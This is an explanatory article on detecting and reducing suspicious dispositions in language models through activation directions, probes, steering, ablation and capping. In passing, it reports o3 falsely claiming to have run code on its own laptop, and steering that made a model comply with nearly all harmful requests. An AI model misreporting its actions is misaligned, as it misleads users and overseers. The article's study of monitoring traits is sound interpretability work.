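# Finding and reducing suspicious dispositions in language models through activation directions

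## What the dispositions are and what a direction in activations is

A large language model is a program that predicts text a small piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer users as a helpful assistant. The resulting assistants have habits. Some flatter, some apologise too much, and some are suspicious without much cause. A suspicious assistant may attribute a neutral event to someone's ill will, keep looking for danger with little reason, or treat something real as staged. Researchers have found that several character traits correspond to directions in the numbers a model computes to predict its next word, and that changing the numbers along one of these directions can strengthen or weaken the trait. Whether this holds for suspicion depends partly on what "suspicion" and "direction" mean.

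A user writes, "I'm in a café and the two people at the next table are talking quietly. Should I order dessert?" A sensible reply is about dessert. An assistant prone to threat attribution, which means explaining an ambiguous event by someone's hostile intent, could answer that the pair are talking quietly because they are discussing the user and mean harm. An assistant showing hypervigilance could offer no theory about them, yet ask whether they have looked over and where the exits are, and bring the pair up again two replies later when the user has moved on to the bill. An assistant with weakened reality-testing would declare that the pair are actors in a staged scene and, on learning that they are the user's aunt and uncle, conclude that the actors were carefully chosen.

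### The clinical terms, and what carries over to a model

Of these dispositions, threat attribution has the best-measured human counterpart, hostile attribution bias. Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, describe this bias as the tendency to interpret social interactions as intentionally hostile. In their example, a driver who is cut off by another car may see an attack and start tailgating, while another driver would see carelessness.

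The questionnaire in their title consists of fifteen short scenes. Five describe accidents, five describe deliberate acts and five leave the intent open, as when you walk past a group of teenagers and hear them laugh. Respondents rate how intentional the act was, how angry they would feel and how much they blame the other person. They also write why the person did it and what they would do about it. Raters then score the written explanations. *Retrieval of negative autobiographical memories is associated with hostile attributions*, for instance, uses a scale from 1 (not at all hostile) to 5 (very hostile). The scoring is reasonably reliable. Two human raters reached an intraclass correlation of 0.80 on hostility (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.73 on aggression in data from 85 adults with traumatic brain injury and 85 without. Lyu and colleagues used these data to train language models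 as automatic raters.

Other questionnaires supply the explanations. In one, respondents read eight scenes, such as someone bumping your arm so that your coffee spills, and rate how likely each of four motives is, from a wish to burn you to an accident. *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated* gives the wording. *The relationship between social media fatigue and online trolling behavior* includes another, in which respondents rate how similar a sentence such as "Someone is in your way" is to a hostile adjective such as "inconsiderate". Both formats should be easy to adapt to a language model, since a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

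Threat attribution in a model is therefore a pattern in its responses, which repeatedly attribute hostile intent across many events that have several ordinary explanations. The accidental and deliberate scenes matter as much as the ambiguous ones, because a model that judged every deliberate insult innocent would score low on hostility but still misjudge people's intentions.

The term "hypervigilance" comes from the literature on trauma. *Neurobiological Alterations in Females With PTSD*, a review of research on post-traumatic stress disorder, defines it as constant awareness of one's surroundings, even in situations one knows to be safe. *Enhancing Agency in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Therapies Through Sensorimotor Technologies* treats it as an attentional bias towards possible threats and adds that it can lead people to misread ambiguous cues, so scanning for danger can contribute to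 hostile explanation. *Auditory verbal hallucinations in schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder* describes a case similar to the café example. After a violent confrontation with a local gang, a man called Rick began to watch for signs of reprisal, and then started to hear passers-by at night suggest that someone would assault him, which the paper explains as false positives.

A model has no heart rate or startle reflex, so many of the clinical signs don't apply to it. One that still does is further searching for danger, which appears as questions, checks and warnings that a response adds when the situation gives little reason for them. One can count these, but one must also judge whether the situation justifies them, because a model whose job is to look for intruders in server logs should keep looking.

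Reality-testing is harder to carry over to language models. According to *Parallel-Distinct Structures of Internal World and External Reality*, the American Psychiatric Glossary defines it as the ability to evaluate the external world objectively and to differentiate it adequately from the internal world. A frightening belief does not by itself mean that this ability has failed. For example, the psychiatric record of one patient in *Secondary psychotic features in refugees diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder* reads "feel persecuted, but know deep inside that it is only thoughts".

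It is not clear what an internal world would be in a language model. According to *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu*, even in people "reality testing" is a term of art and may not refer to a single mental process. Clinicians' narrower idea of belief flexibility is easier to apply to models. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* divides it into considering that one may be mistaken, reviewing the belief against newer evidence, and generating alternatives. In the test described in *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions*, an interviewer asks the person how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that they are mistaken. The interviewer then describes hypothetical evidence that clearly contradicts the belief and notes whether the person's conviction changes or they dismiss the evidence.

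Both questions can be applied to text. A model shows weakened reality-testing when it fails to check a claim about what is real against the evidence it has, or fails to revise the claim when the evidence goes against it. Evaluation suspicion, a model's belief that its situation is a test, is not in itself a failure of reality-testing, because developers test models constantly and the belief is often correct.

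Much of this is commonly called paranoia. Gary, Richey and Walsh (2025), in *Paranoia*, an entry in a psychiatric guide from Johns Hopkins University, place it on a continuum that runs from fear of rejection, through the suspicion that others are talking about you, to fixed delusions that survive clear contradictory evidence. Freeman, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *The revised Green et al., Paranoid Thoughts Scale (R-GPTS)*, collected answers from 10,551 people to a questionnaire that separated ideas of reference (others are talking about me) from ideas of persecution (others mean me harm), and found that its original two-part structure fitted the answers inadequately. The revised version still has two scales, with items such as "I often heard people referring to me" (quoted in *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences*). Since these divisions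 were hard to draw in people, the three dispositions may not be separate inside a model, even though they have separate definitions.

Calling a model hypervigilant, in the sense above, describes a pattern in what it writes. It does not imply that the model is ill or that it experiences anything. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to speak of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

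### Whose suspicion is it?

A suspicious disposition shows when a model is suspicious while answering in its own role, though nobody has asked for suspicion and the situation does not call for it, as in the café example. A model needs to represent suspicion internally to write a good summary of a report about a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him. If a user asks for a monologue by a paranoid spy, the model should write suspicious sentences in the first person for as long as the user wants, but neither task makes it a suspicious assistant.

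The concept, the character and the assistant's own disposition are easy to define separately, but they may share machinery inside the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offers one explanation. It argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first, general training (pre-training), because predicting what someone will write next requires some picture of that person's beliefs and aims. Post-training, which comes later, draws out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, the language model is something like an author and the Assistant something like a character in the author's story, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. Marks and colleagues expect the causes of dangerous behaviour to look familiar to people, and they give paranoia as an example. Training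 text contains many thrillers and conspiracy forums, so suspicious characters would be among the characters a model learns to simulate.

Some of the evidence is behavioural. OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote panicky text while playing Pokémon, apparently at moments when its reasoning also got worse. Developers had no obvious reason to train for either behaviour, and a model could plausibly have picked up both from human writing in its training data.

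Studies of model activations give more direct evidence about directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from before it had any assistant training. The checkpoints continued text about a character called Alex, who was, for example, out to cause harm, and the study extracted a direction for the trait from the activations. Directions extracted this way also changed the behaviour of the finished assistant, and usable ones appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The study covered malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, so it supports the account for related traits but is not direct evidence about suspicion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) gives similar evidence for emotion, which its probes could read from models without assistant training as well as from models with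 it.

The account has weaknesses, several of which Marks and colleagues raise themselves. Models make mistakes that few human characters would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the underlying model, just as a character may repeat an author's factual error. That is plausible, but a similar explanation could cover a great deal of inhuman behaviour, which makes the account less useful for prediction. They also concede that representations left over from pre-training may be the ones researchers find easiest to interpret, which would bias the evidence in their favour. They leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents the underlying idea as a hypothesis, which seems appropriate.

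If the account is even roughly right, the same quantity in the activations could be high for both the spy in the novel and the assistant that misjudges the café. A high reading would then show that suspicion is present somewhere in the text, but not whose it is.

### Activations and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, two openly available models often used in this research, have 64 and 80 layers respectively. Each layer computes an update from the token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation here means the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token.

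An activation in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Moving in a particular direction through this space may correspond to a change in meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces this idea to Word2vec, an early system that represented words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave a result close to the list for "queen".

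Researchers usually find a direction for a trait by subtracting the mean activation of responses without the trait from the mean activation of responses with it. For example, in a model whose activations have only three numbers, responses that explain ambiguous events by hostile intent might have a mean activation of (3, 1, 2), and responses that explain the same events innocently might have a mean of (1, 1, 0.5). The difference is (2, 0, 1.5), and its length is √(4 + 0 + 2.25) = 2.5. Dividing the difference by its length gives (0.8, 0, 0.6), a direction of length 1. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, come from this kind of subtraction. Emotion vectors are directions for emotion concepts, and researchers find them from text in which a character has the emotion.

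Now the model processes the café message and produces the activation (2, 3, 1). Its projection, the number that tells how far it lies along the direction, comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2

The café activation's projection of 2.2 means little without a comparison. The hostile mean projects to 3.6 and the innocent mean to 1.1, so the café activation lies between them, slightly nearer the innocent mean. Since innocent responses average 1.1, a projection of zero does not mark the point where suspicion disappears.

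The middle number is 3 in the café activation and 1 in both means. This is unusual, but the direction does not reflect it at all, because a direction captures only what differed between the two sets of responses. It also captures everything that differed, so if the hostile responses also mentioned strangers more often, part of the "hostility" direction is a direction for strangers.

### Subtracting, ablating and capping

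Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, or subtracts one, while the model runs. Subtracting one unit of the direction from (2, 3, 1) gives (1.2, 3, 0.4), whose projection is 1.2. The relative size of this change depends on the activation's length, which is about 3.74 here, so one unit is roughly 27% of it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set their steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length because activation lengths change a good deal over training. Formulas differ in whether they first divide the difference by its own length. Lambert multiplies the undivided difference, which is (2, 0, 1.5) in the toy case, so a multiplier of −0.4 would produce the same subtraction.

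Ablation removes the whole component along the direction. That component is 2.2 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (1.76, 0, 1.32), and subtracting it leaves (0.24, 3, −0.32), whose projection onto the direction is 0.

Capping acts only when the projection leaves a set range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced it as a floor, to keep a model from drifting too far from its usual assistant character, and note that swapping one function in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling. A ceiling is what an unwanted trait needs. With activation *h*, unit direction *v* and threshold *τ*, the rule is

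*h* ← *h* − *v* · max(projection − *τ*, 0)

If the threshold is 1.5, the café activation's projection exceeds it by 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) from the activation gives (1.44, 3, 0.58), which has a projection of 1.5.

The operations differ more clearly on an activation that had nothing wrong with it, say (0.5, 3, 0), with a projection of 0.4.

| Operation | Café activation, projection 2.2 | Unsuspicious activation, projection 0.4 |
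|---|---|---|
| Subtract one unit | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 (no change) |

Subtraction lowers every activation by the same amount, including those that were already low. Ablation sets every activation to the same value, which in this example is below the innocent mean of 1.1 and outside the range of ordinary responses. Capping leaves the unsuspicious activation unchanged, but no formula gives the threshold, so someone has to choose it. Lu and colleagues recorded projections for 912,000 responses, compared several cut-offs and chose the 25th percentile as the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities. They also had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages, so a cap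 of 1.5 depends on both the model and the text used to measure it.

### What reading and intervening can establish

Computing a projection doesn't change the model, so it can only show that the projection correlates with a behaviour. Lu and colleagues studied a related trait, distance from the default assistant character. They opened conversations by asking Qwen 3 32B to play one of 275 roles, recorded the projection of its first reply, and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. These correlations are moderate, and roles at similar distances can behave differently. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

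An intervention changes the activations along a direction but keeps the prompt the same, so it tests whether the direction affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations slightly away from the assistant end, models became more likely to fully adopt other identities. When they pushed harder, the text turned mystical and theatrical. The direction does affect behaviour, but a stronger push may produce a different effect rather than more of the same one. A hard enough push in almost any direction may also make the text incoherent, which would remove suspicious accusations along with everything else. Careful studies therefore score coherence as well as the trait, and compare the result with arbitrary directions, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with random and shuffled controls.

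Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that component. If removing the component eliminates hostile explanations and the text stays coherent, the model was probably using it. If the explanations persist, the result is less conclusive, because later layers may rebuild the same information or carry it along another direction.

Even a clean causal result doesn't establish what the direction represents. Suppose that subtracting the toy direction stops the model from accusing the couple in the café. The direction might represent hostile attribution or something broader, such as any mention of bad intent. The questionnaire's deliberate scenes can help decide between these. If the steered model also describes an open insult as a misunderstanding, the researcher has found a direction for bad intent in general and has made the model worse at recognising bad intent.

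## Evidence from reading activations

The usual method for finding a character trait's direction comes from Chen and colleagues, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises their work. They used two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and ran some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. None of these traits is a form of suspicion, but the method requires only a definition of the trait, so in principle it should also work for threat attribution.

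### From a description to a vector

A language model first uses the description of the trait to write pairs of opposed instructions, one telling a model to show the trait and the other to avoid it. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear, and a rubric for a judge model. Lu and colleagues published a full template for this step, which they used for 240 traits. The template specifies five pairs of instructions and forty questions, and excludes questions that openly request the trait.

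The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues here, kept an answer only if the judge gave it at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. This filter is needed because models don't always follow the instructions. If half the answers written under "be suspicious" are calm, their average activation is a poor measure of suspicion.

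The next step is to average the residual stream over each answer's tokens, which gives one list of numbers per layer, and then subtract the mean for one set of answers from the mean for the other. A model with 28 layers therefore yields 28 persona vectors for a trait, and researchers have to choose one. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran the procedure on 53 traits in two open models. They added each trait's vector at several layers and chose the layer where the judge's trait score rose most. In Qwen3-8B, the best layers for nearly all traits were close together, and layer 20 was the most common. This method selects a layer for steering. If the vector is only for reading, it makes more sense to choose the layer where projections best predict the trait, as long as the reported result comes from different questions than those used to choose the layer.

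The procedure can fail at the second step. One of Zeng and colleagues' models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil answers when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, so there were no evil answers from which to compute the vector. A model is less likely to refuse an instruction to be suspicious, but it might add a disclaimer to every answer, and the vector would then partly represent disclaimers.

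Chen and colleagues tested whether the vectors can be used for monitoring. They paired different questions with system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection before the model began its reply. According to Anthropic, high projections came before evil, sycophantic or hallucinated replies, so a monitor could in principle raise an alarm before the model had written anything.

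This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test. When a prompt tells a model to be evil, the projection may be high simply because the model has just read about evil. A more convincing test would keep the system prompt fixed and check whether the projection still separates the questions that get evil replies from those that don't.

Detectors that learn from labelled examples can be quite accurate. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained a predictor on each layer's activations, extracted the directions that most influenced each predictor's output, and combined them across layers. The predictors can be nonlinear, unlike a difference of means. On HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, their best detector classified 93.8% of the test texts correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When asked directly, Llama classified 60.0% correctly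 and GPT-4o 65.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the detector, because it had learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark while the two models were only prompted. Still, Llama's activations clearly contained information about hallucination that did not show up in its answers. It is unknown whether activations also contain such hidden information about suspicion.

### A recipe for threat attribution

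Here is what the materials for threat attribution could look like.

- Instruction with the trait: "When someone describes an unclear event, explain it by another person's wish to harm them, even if ordinary explanations fit as well."
- Instruction without the trait: "When someone describes an unclear event, give the explanation that best fits the facts, and mention a wish to harm only if the facts point to it."
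- Question: "My parcel says 'delivered' but it isn't here. What do you think happened?"
- Question: "My manager moved our Tuesday meeting and didn't say why. What do you make of it?"

The second instruction specifies accuracy and doesn't mention kindness. Lu and colleagues' template uses the opposing behaviour, and the opposite of suspicion could easily be written as "assume that everyone means well". The subtraction would then give a direction from naive trust to suspicion, and steering a model away from suspicion would make it more naive.

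Success requires new questions on new topics, such as two hundred ambiguous events involving landlords, online games and lost luggage. A researcher would record the projection just before each reply, sample several replies, and have a judge model count how many attribute the event to hostile intent. With the system prompt held fixed, the projection should be higher for events that receive more hostile explanations. An ordinary assistant may give so few hostile explanations that there is no variation to predict. The researcher could create variation by using milder and stronger versions of the suspicious instruction, and would then analyze each version separately.

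The test set also needs openly deliberate acts, such as a colleague admitting to deleting your files out of spite, to show whether the direction represents bad intent in general. Such a direction could still be useful, because a suspicious disposition might be a tendency toward high projections onto it when the facts give no reason to infer bad intent. In that case, there would be no separate "suspicious assistant" direction to find.

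### The nearest existing studies

A brief search of preprints found no study that extracts a direction for threat attribution, hypervigilance or weakened reality-testing as tendencies of an assistant, though one may well exist. Zeng and colleagues' 53 traits include neuroticism and, for models acting as clinicians, a tendency to over-pathologise, but none of these three dispositions. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports threat-related behaviour in four models, but notes that probing studies or controlled training experiments would still be needed to show that an internal representation of threat plays a causal role. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models to be suspicious, but its evidence comes from their output probabilities.

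The closest match is Wu and Shi (2026), *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They gave Gemma 4 12B a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The model then rates statements about Dr Bauer's motives, including that he wanted to harm or humiliate others. The story doesn't establish his motives, so the ratings measure attributed hostile intent much as the questionnaires for people do. One difference is that the supposed target is the colleague, and neither the model nor the user is under threat.

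Wu and Shi used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, to read the attribution. They described 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differ only in the sentence that gives the person's motive: duty, concern for others, self-interest or intent to harm. They tested the probe for intent to harm on events left out of its training, and used a layer only if the probe reached an AUC of at least 0.8. (AUC is the chance that a text with the property scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They also required that the probe's output barely change when the text included the irrelevant remark that Dr Bauer acted "on a Tuesday afternoon", and that the probe not detect a wish to harm in a sentence denying that he wanted to harm his colleague.

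The probe's readings are scaled so that texts about duty average 0 and texts about intent to harm average 1. The model's own ratings are on a matching scale.

| Version of the story | Reading from activations | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the compliance office | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Reports to the authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Reports to a newspaper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| States that he wanted to harm his colleague | 0.90 to 1.01 | 0.52 to 1.02 |

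A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20, so the probe responds to an implied motive as well as a stated one. In the first two rows the reading is slightly higher than the rating, but the difference is within the uncertainty. As far as this direction shows, the model was no more suspicious of Dr Bauer than its ratings indicated.

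Gemma was less suspicious than human participants, rating intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower on a six-point scale. When people explained a similar case in their own words, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers named a wish to harm, take revenge on or embarrass the colleagues. At most 1% of Gemma's answers did, but this rose to between 55% and 93% when the story included a grudge. Four Claude models and five models from other developers also rated intent to harm lower than people did when the whistleblower reported the fraud. These results don't show that the human ratings are correct, and other stories might give different results because a man who reports fraud is a sympathetic figure. But they suggest that anyone looking for excessive threat attribution in an ordinary assistant may have to induce it first.

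Wu and Shi also intervened at layer 33 by adding 0.88 times the difference between the mean activation for intent to harm and the mean for duty. This raised the ratings of intent to harm to the human level, but it also raised ratings of self-interest almost to the human level and further increased ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. The direction is therefore not specific to hostile intent. Wu and Shi conclude that such shifts act by valence (whether a motive is good or bad) rather than on single motives, though the rise in concern for others does not fit that description very well.

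A direction that is good for reading an attribution can be nearly useless for changing it. In an earlier run, they had tried moving activations along the probe's own direction. Shifts of up to five times the distance between the two groups of texts changed the ratings by at most 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, and much larger shifts stopped the model from answering with a number at all.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied the related property of perceived threat between groups. They extracted one vector for threats to safety and resources and another for threats to values and traditions, using 120 short scenes per condition and matched scenes in which the other group behaves peacefully. On 300 new scenes per condition, threatening scenes projected 2.90 standard deviations higher than the matched peaceful scenes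 on the first vector and 1.25 higher on the second.

These effects are large, but the scenes state the threat outright. A model is correct to represent a threat when a story says that the other group is attacking, so the vectors track threats in the text rather than a tendency to see threats where there are none. Abdurahman and colleagues also built a vector for the model's own hostility from hostile and non-hostile replies. Statements that an agent felt threatened projected much higher on this vector than statements that it did not. A direction for "others are hostile to me" may therefore overlap substantially with one for "I am hostile to others", and a study of threat attribution would have to separate them.

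### Ruling out other explanations

A probe that is accurate on new examples of the same kind may still fail on other kinds. Beaglehole and colleagues took directions learned from hallucinated answers to questions and applied them to hallucinations in general. The accuracy of a standard single-layer probe fell from 92.8% on the original task to 71.0%, which is worse than the 76.8% achieved by asking Llama directly. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.24. Their best combined detector did better, with 84.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.72. A suspicion probe trained on stories about neighbours and colleagues could fail in the same way on server logs or a business negotiation, and the failure would only show up if the probe were tested there.

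Negative wording is a confound because hostile explanations contain more unpleasant words than innocent ones. "The storm wrecked my fence and ruined the garden" describes damage that nobody intended, while "She smiled and left my name off the list on purpose" describes a clearly hostile act in mild words. A direction for hostile intent should give the second sentence the higher projection, while a direction for unpleasantness would probably give the first sentence the higher projection.

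Random directions provide a baseline, but for reading activations it is more informative to shuffle the labels "suspicious" and "not suspicious" and rerun the entire extraction many times. This shows how well the procedure does when there is nothing to find. For interventions, a random vector can be too weak a control. When Wu and Shi added five random directions of the same length as their real shift, the model almost entirely stopped answering with a number. The real direction is evidently not arbitrary, but this result is little evidence of what it represents. They also used the difference between two other motives as a control, which is a fairer comparison.

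Fear and suspicion often occur together, but each can occur alone. A hiker caught in a thunderstorm may be afraid without suspecting anyone, and a customs officer may assume without fear that every traveller is lying. With enough texts that show both, neither, or only one of the two, one can check whether the projection changes with suspicion while fear stays constant. There is some reason to expect that it would, though only from related evidence. Among 171 emotion vectors from a Claude model, those for "paranoid", "suspicious" and "vigilant" formed a separate cluster from those for "afraid" and "anxious".

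Separating suspicion from refusal is harder, since models tend to refuse people they have reason to distrust. An exploratory experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B addressed this problem for a related property, trust in the user, defined as the assumption that the user means well. It used two sets of 1,200 artificial conversations in which users asked for confidential information or for help with technology that could be misused. In the first set, the assistant helped trustworthy users and refused untrustworthy ones, so a probe could classify the conversations perfectly by detecting refusal instead of trust. In the second set, the assistant refused everyone, so a probe could not use refusal to tell which users were trustworthy.

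The researchers then took a separate direction for compliance and removed its component from the trust direction. The remaining direction still made the 3B model respond to nearly all of 200 harmful requests. Subtracting the compliance direction also made the models refuse far too many harmless requests that looked harmful, whereas subtracting the trust direction left the refusal rate much closer to normal, especially in the 8B model. Trust and refusal therefore seem to be at least partly distinct inside these models.

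It is less clear that the direction represents trust. All the conversations were about things a professional might have a legitimate reason to ask about, so the probe may have detected a professional context, or a generally favorable view of any request. Adding the direction made the 3B model call users trustworthy even when they described themselves as deceptive, but subtracting it did not make the model call anyone untrustworthy. The model replied instead that it didn't have enough evidence to judge. Distrust is apparently not just the opposite of trust, so reversing a trust vector is no substitute for extracting a direction for threat attribution.

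A genuine suspicion direction may also be related to refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) claims in its title that refusal depends on the character a model has adopted, and a suspicious character would presumably refuse more. But the projection should still vary with suspicion among conversations that all end in refusal, or all end in help. The same paper extracts one vector from instructions of the form "I am X", where the model has the trait, and another from "You are X", where the user has it, then subtracts the second from the first. With "suspicious" in place of X, this could help to distinguish a suspicious assistant from one talking to a suspicious user.

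### One direction or three

If the vectors for all three dispositions pass these checks, the simplest way to compare them is by cosine similarity, which is the projection of one direction onto another when both have length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the toy model with three numbers per activation, the hostility direction was (0.8, 0, 0.6). If the hypervigilance direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8), its cosine with the hostility direction would be 0.48 + 0 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the two would be nearly the same. A reality-testing direction of (0, 1, 0) would have a cosine of 0 with both.

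Cosines measured in a real model are harder to interpret. The cosine between the vectors for two unpleasant traits, such as suspicion and rudeness, is a better baseline than chance, because any two such vectors may have a cosine of around 0.3. That is far above chance in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 3,584 numbers per activation. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero (the standard deviation is 1/√3584).

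Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for the same traits from dialogue, narration and descriptions of a character. The cosines between vectors for the same trait were below 0.5, even though each kind of vector could steer the model. So a cosine of 0.45 between threat attribution and hypervigilance could mean that they are different dispositions with something in common, or one disposition measured in two ways. To find out, the researcher would have to extract vectors for each disposition from several kinds of text and check whether vectors for different dispositions are further apart than vectors for the same one.

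Cross-prediction avoids some of this by testing how well each disposition's direction predicts the other dispositions in new responses. For example, it uses projections onto the threat attribution direction to predict hypervigilance. The AUC values in this table are invented.

| Direction extracted from | Predicting threat attribution | Predicting hypervigilance | Predicting weakened reality-testing |
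|---|---|---|---|
| Threat attribution | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Hypervigilance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Weakened reality-testing | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

With results like these, threat attribution and hypervigilance would largely share a direction, while weakened reality-testing would have its own. Values would be high everywhere if all three shared one direction, and only on the diagonal if each had a separate one. A fourth column for pessimism or rudeness would help check that the directions are specific to suspicion. If the threat-attribution direction also predicts rudeness at 0.84, it represents unpleasantness in general.

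This evidence depends on texts in which the dispositions vary independently. If every response that accuses the couple in the café also asks where the exits are, the vectors for threat attribution and hypervigilance will be almost identical whatever the model does internally, and each will predict the other's trait. The texts must therefore include responses that accuse without scanning for danger, some that scan without accusing, and some that calmly insist the café is a film set. Three dispositions give eight combinations. A few are awkward to write, but others are easy to imagine, such as a suspicious assistant that readily drops its suspicion when shown evidence, or a trusting one that holds on to a delusion.

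A further test is to subtract from the hypervigilance direction its component along the threat-attribution direction, as the trust experiment did with compliance, and check whether the remainder still predicts hypervigilance. If its AUC drops to about 0.5, this method can find no direction specific to hypervigilance. If the AUC stays well above 0.5, the two dispositions are partly separate, and it may be possible to reduce one without much effect on the other.

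## Evidence from steering

Steering can show whether a direction affects behaviour, which readings alone cannot. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed steering studies, though it covers emotions, which are related to suspicion but distinct from it. The study used some of its 171 emotion vectors, mentioned above, to steer Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model compared activities, read a company's emails and wrote code.

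### From stories to emotion vectors

The model itself wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion word, about 205,000 in all. Each story follows a character who feels the emotion. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, thoughts and dialogue. Many topics are ambiguous events, such as someone receiving flowers with no card or a partner taking secret phone calls. Every emotion got the same topics, so the stories for "paranoid" and "grateful" should differ mainly in how the character interprets the event. A study of threat attribution would need similar material, but the suspicion in these stories belongs to a character.

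Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens, starting at the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they averaged the results over all its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. A persona vector, by contrast, is the difference between activations with a trait and without it. The "paranoid" vector represents how paranoid characters differ from the average emotional character, and many of the characters in that average are frightened or angry.

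The last step removes variation unrelated to emotion. The researchers recorded activations on emotionless dialogues, found the directions along which these varied most (their principal components), and kept enough of them to account for half of the variance. They then removed each emotion vector's component along those directions. In the toy model with three numbers per activation, if activations on emotionless dialogues varied mostly in the first number, this step would turn the hostility direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) into (0, 0, 0.6). The main findings also held without this step.

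Several checks suggest that the vectors respond to meaning. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol, and only the dose varies between prompts. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the projection onto "afraid" rose and the projection onto "calm" fell. Another check computes which tokens a vector would make more or less likely if it acted directly on the model's output. The "afraid" vector makes "panic", "terror" and "paran" (presumably the start of "paranoid") more likely, while the "inspired" vector makes "paran" and "surveillance" less likely. Fear and paranoia therefore share some vocabulary in this model, but this is little evidence of how a frightened or paranoid assistant would behave.

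Vocabulary could also explain why an emotion can be read from a model's activations. A story can avoid the word "desperate" and still be full of words that usually appear near it, like the one about a man who faces arrest after losing his job and his wife. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the protocol with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. These were enough to identify the emotion in stories on new topics, even when the stories never named it. Directions built from stories scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher in AUC than the vectors for the emotion words alone, but the emotion words alone reproduced most of the result. So reading an emotion from activations is weak evidence that the model represents more than the meanings of individual words. This objection is weaker against evidence from steering, especially where steering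 changes what the model does without adding any emotional words.

### Preferences

The first steering experiment concerned the model's preferences among 64 activities. The model chose between every pair in both orders, making 4,032 choices, which Sofroniew and colleagues converted into Elo scores, the ratings used in competitive chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities whose activations projected more strongly onto the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while stronger projections onto "hostile" tended to go with lower scores (r = −0.74).

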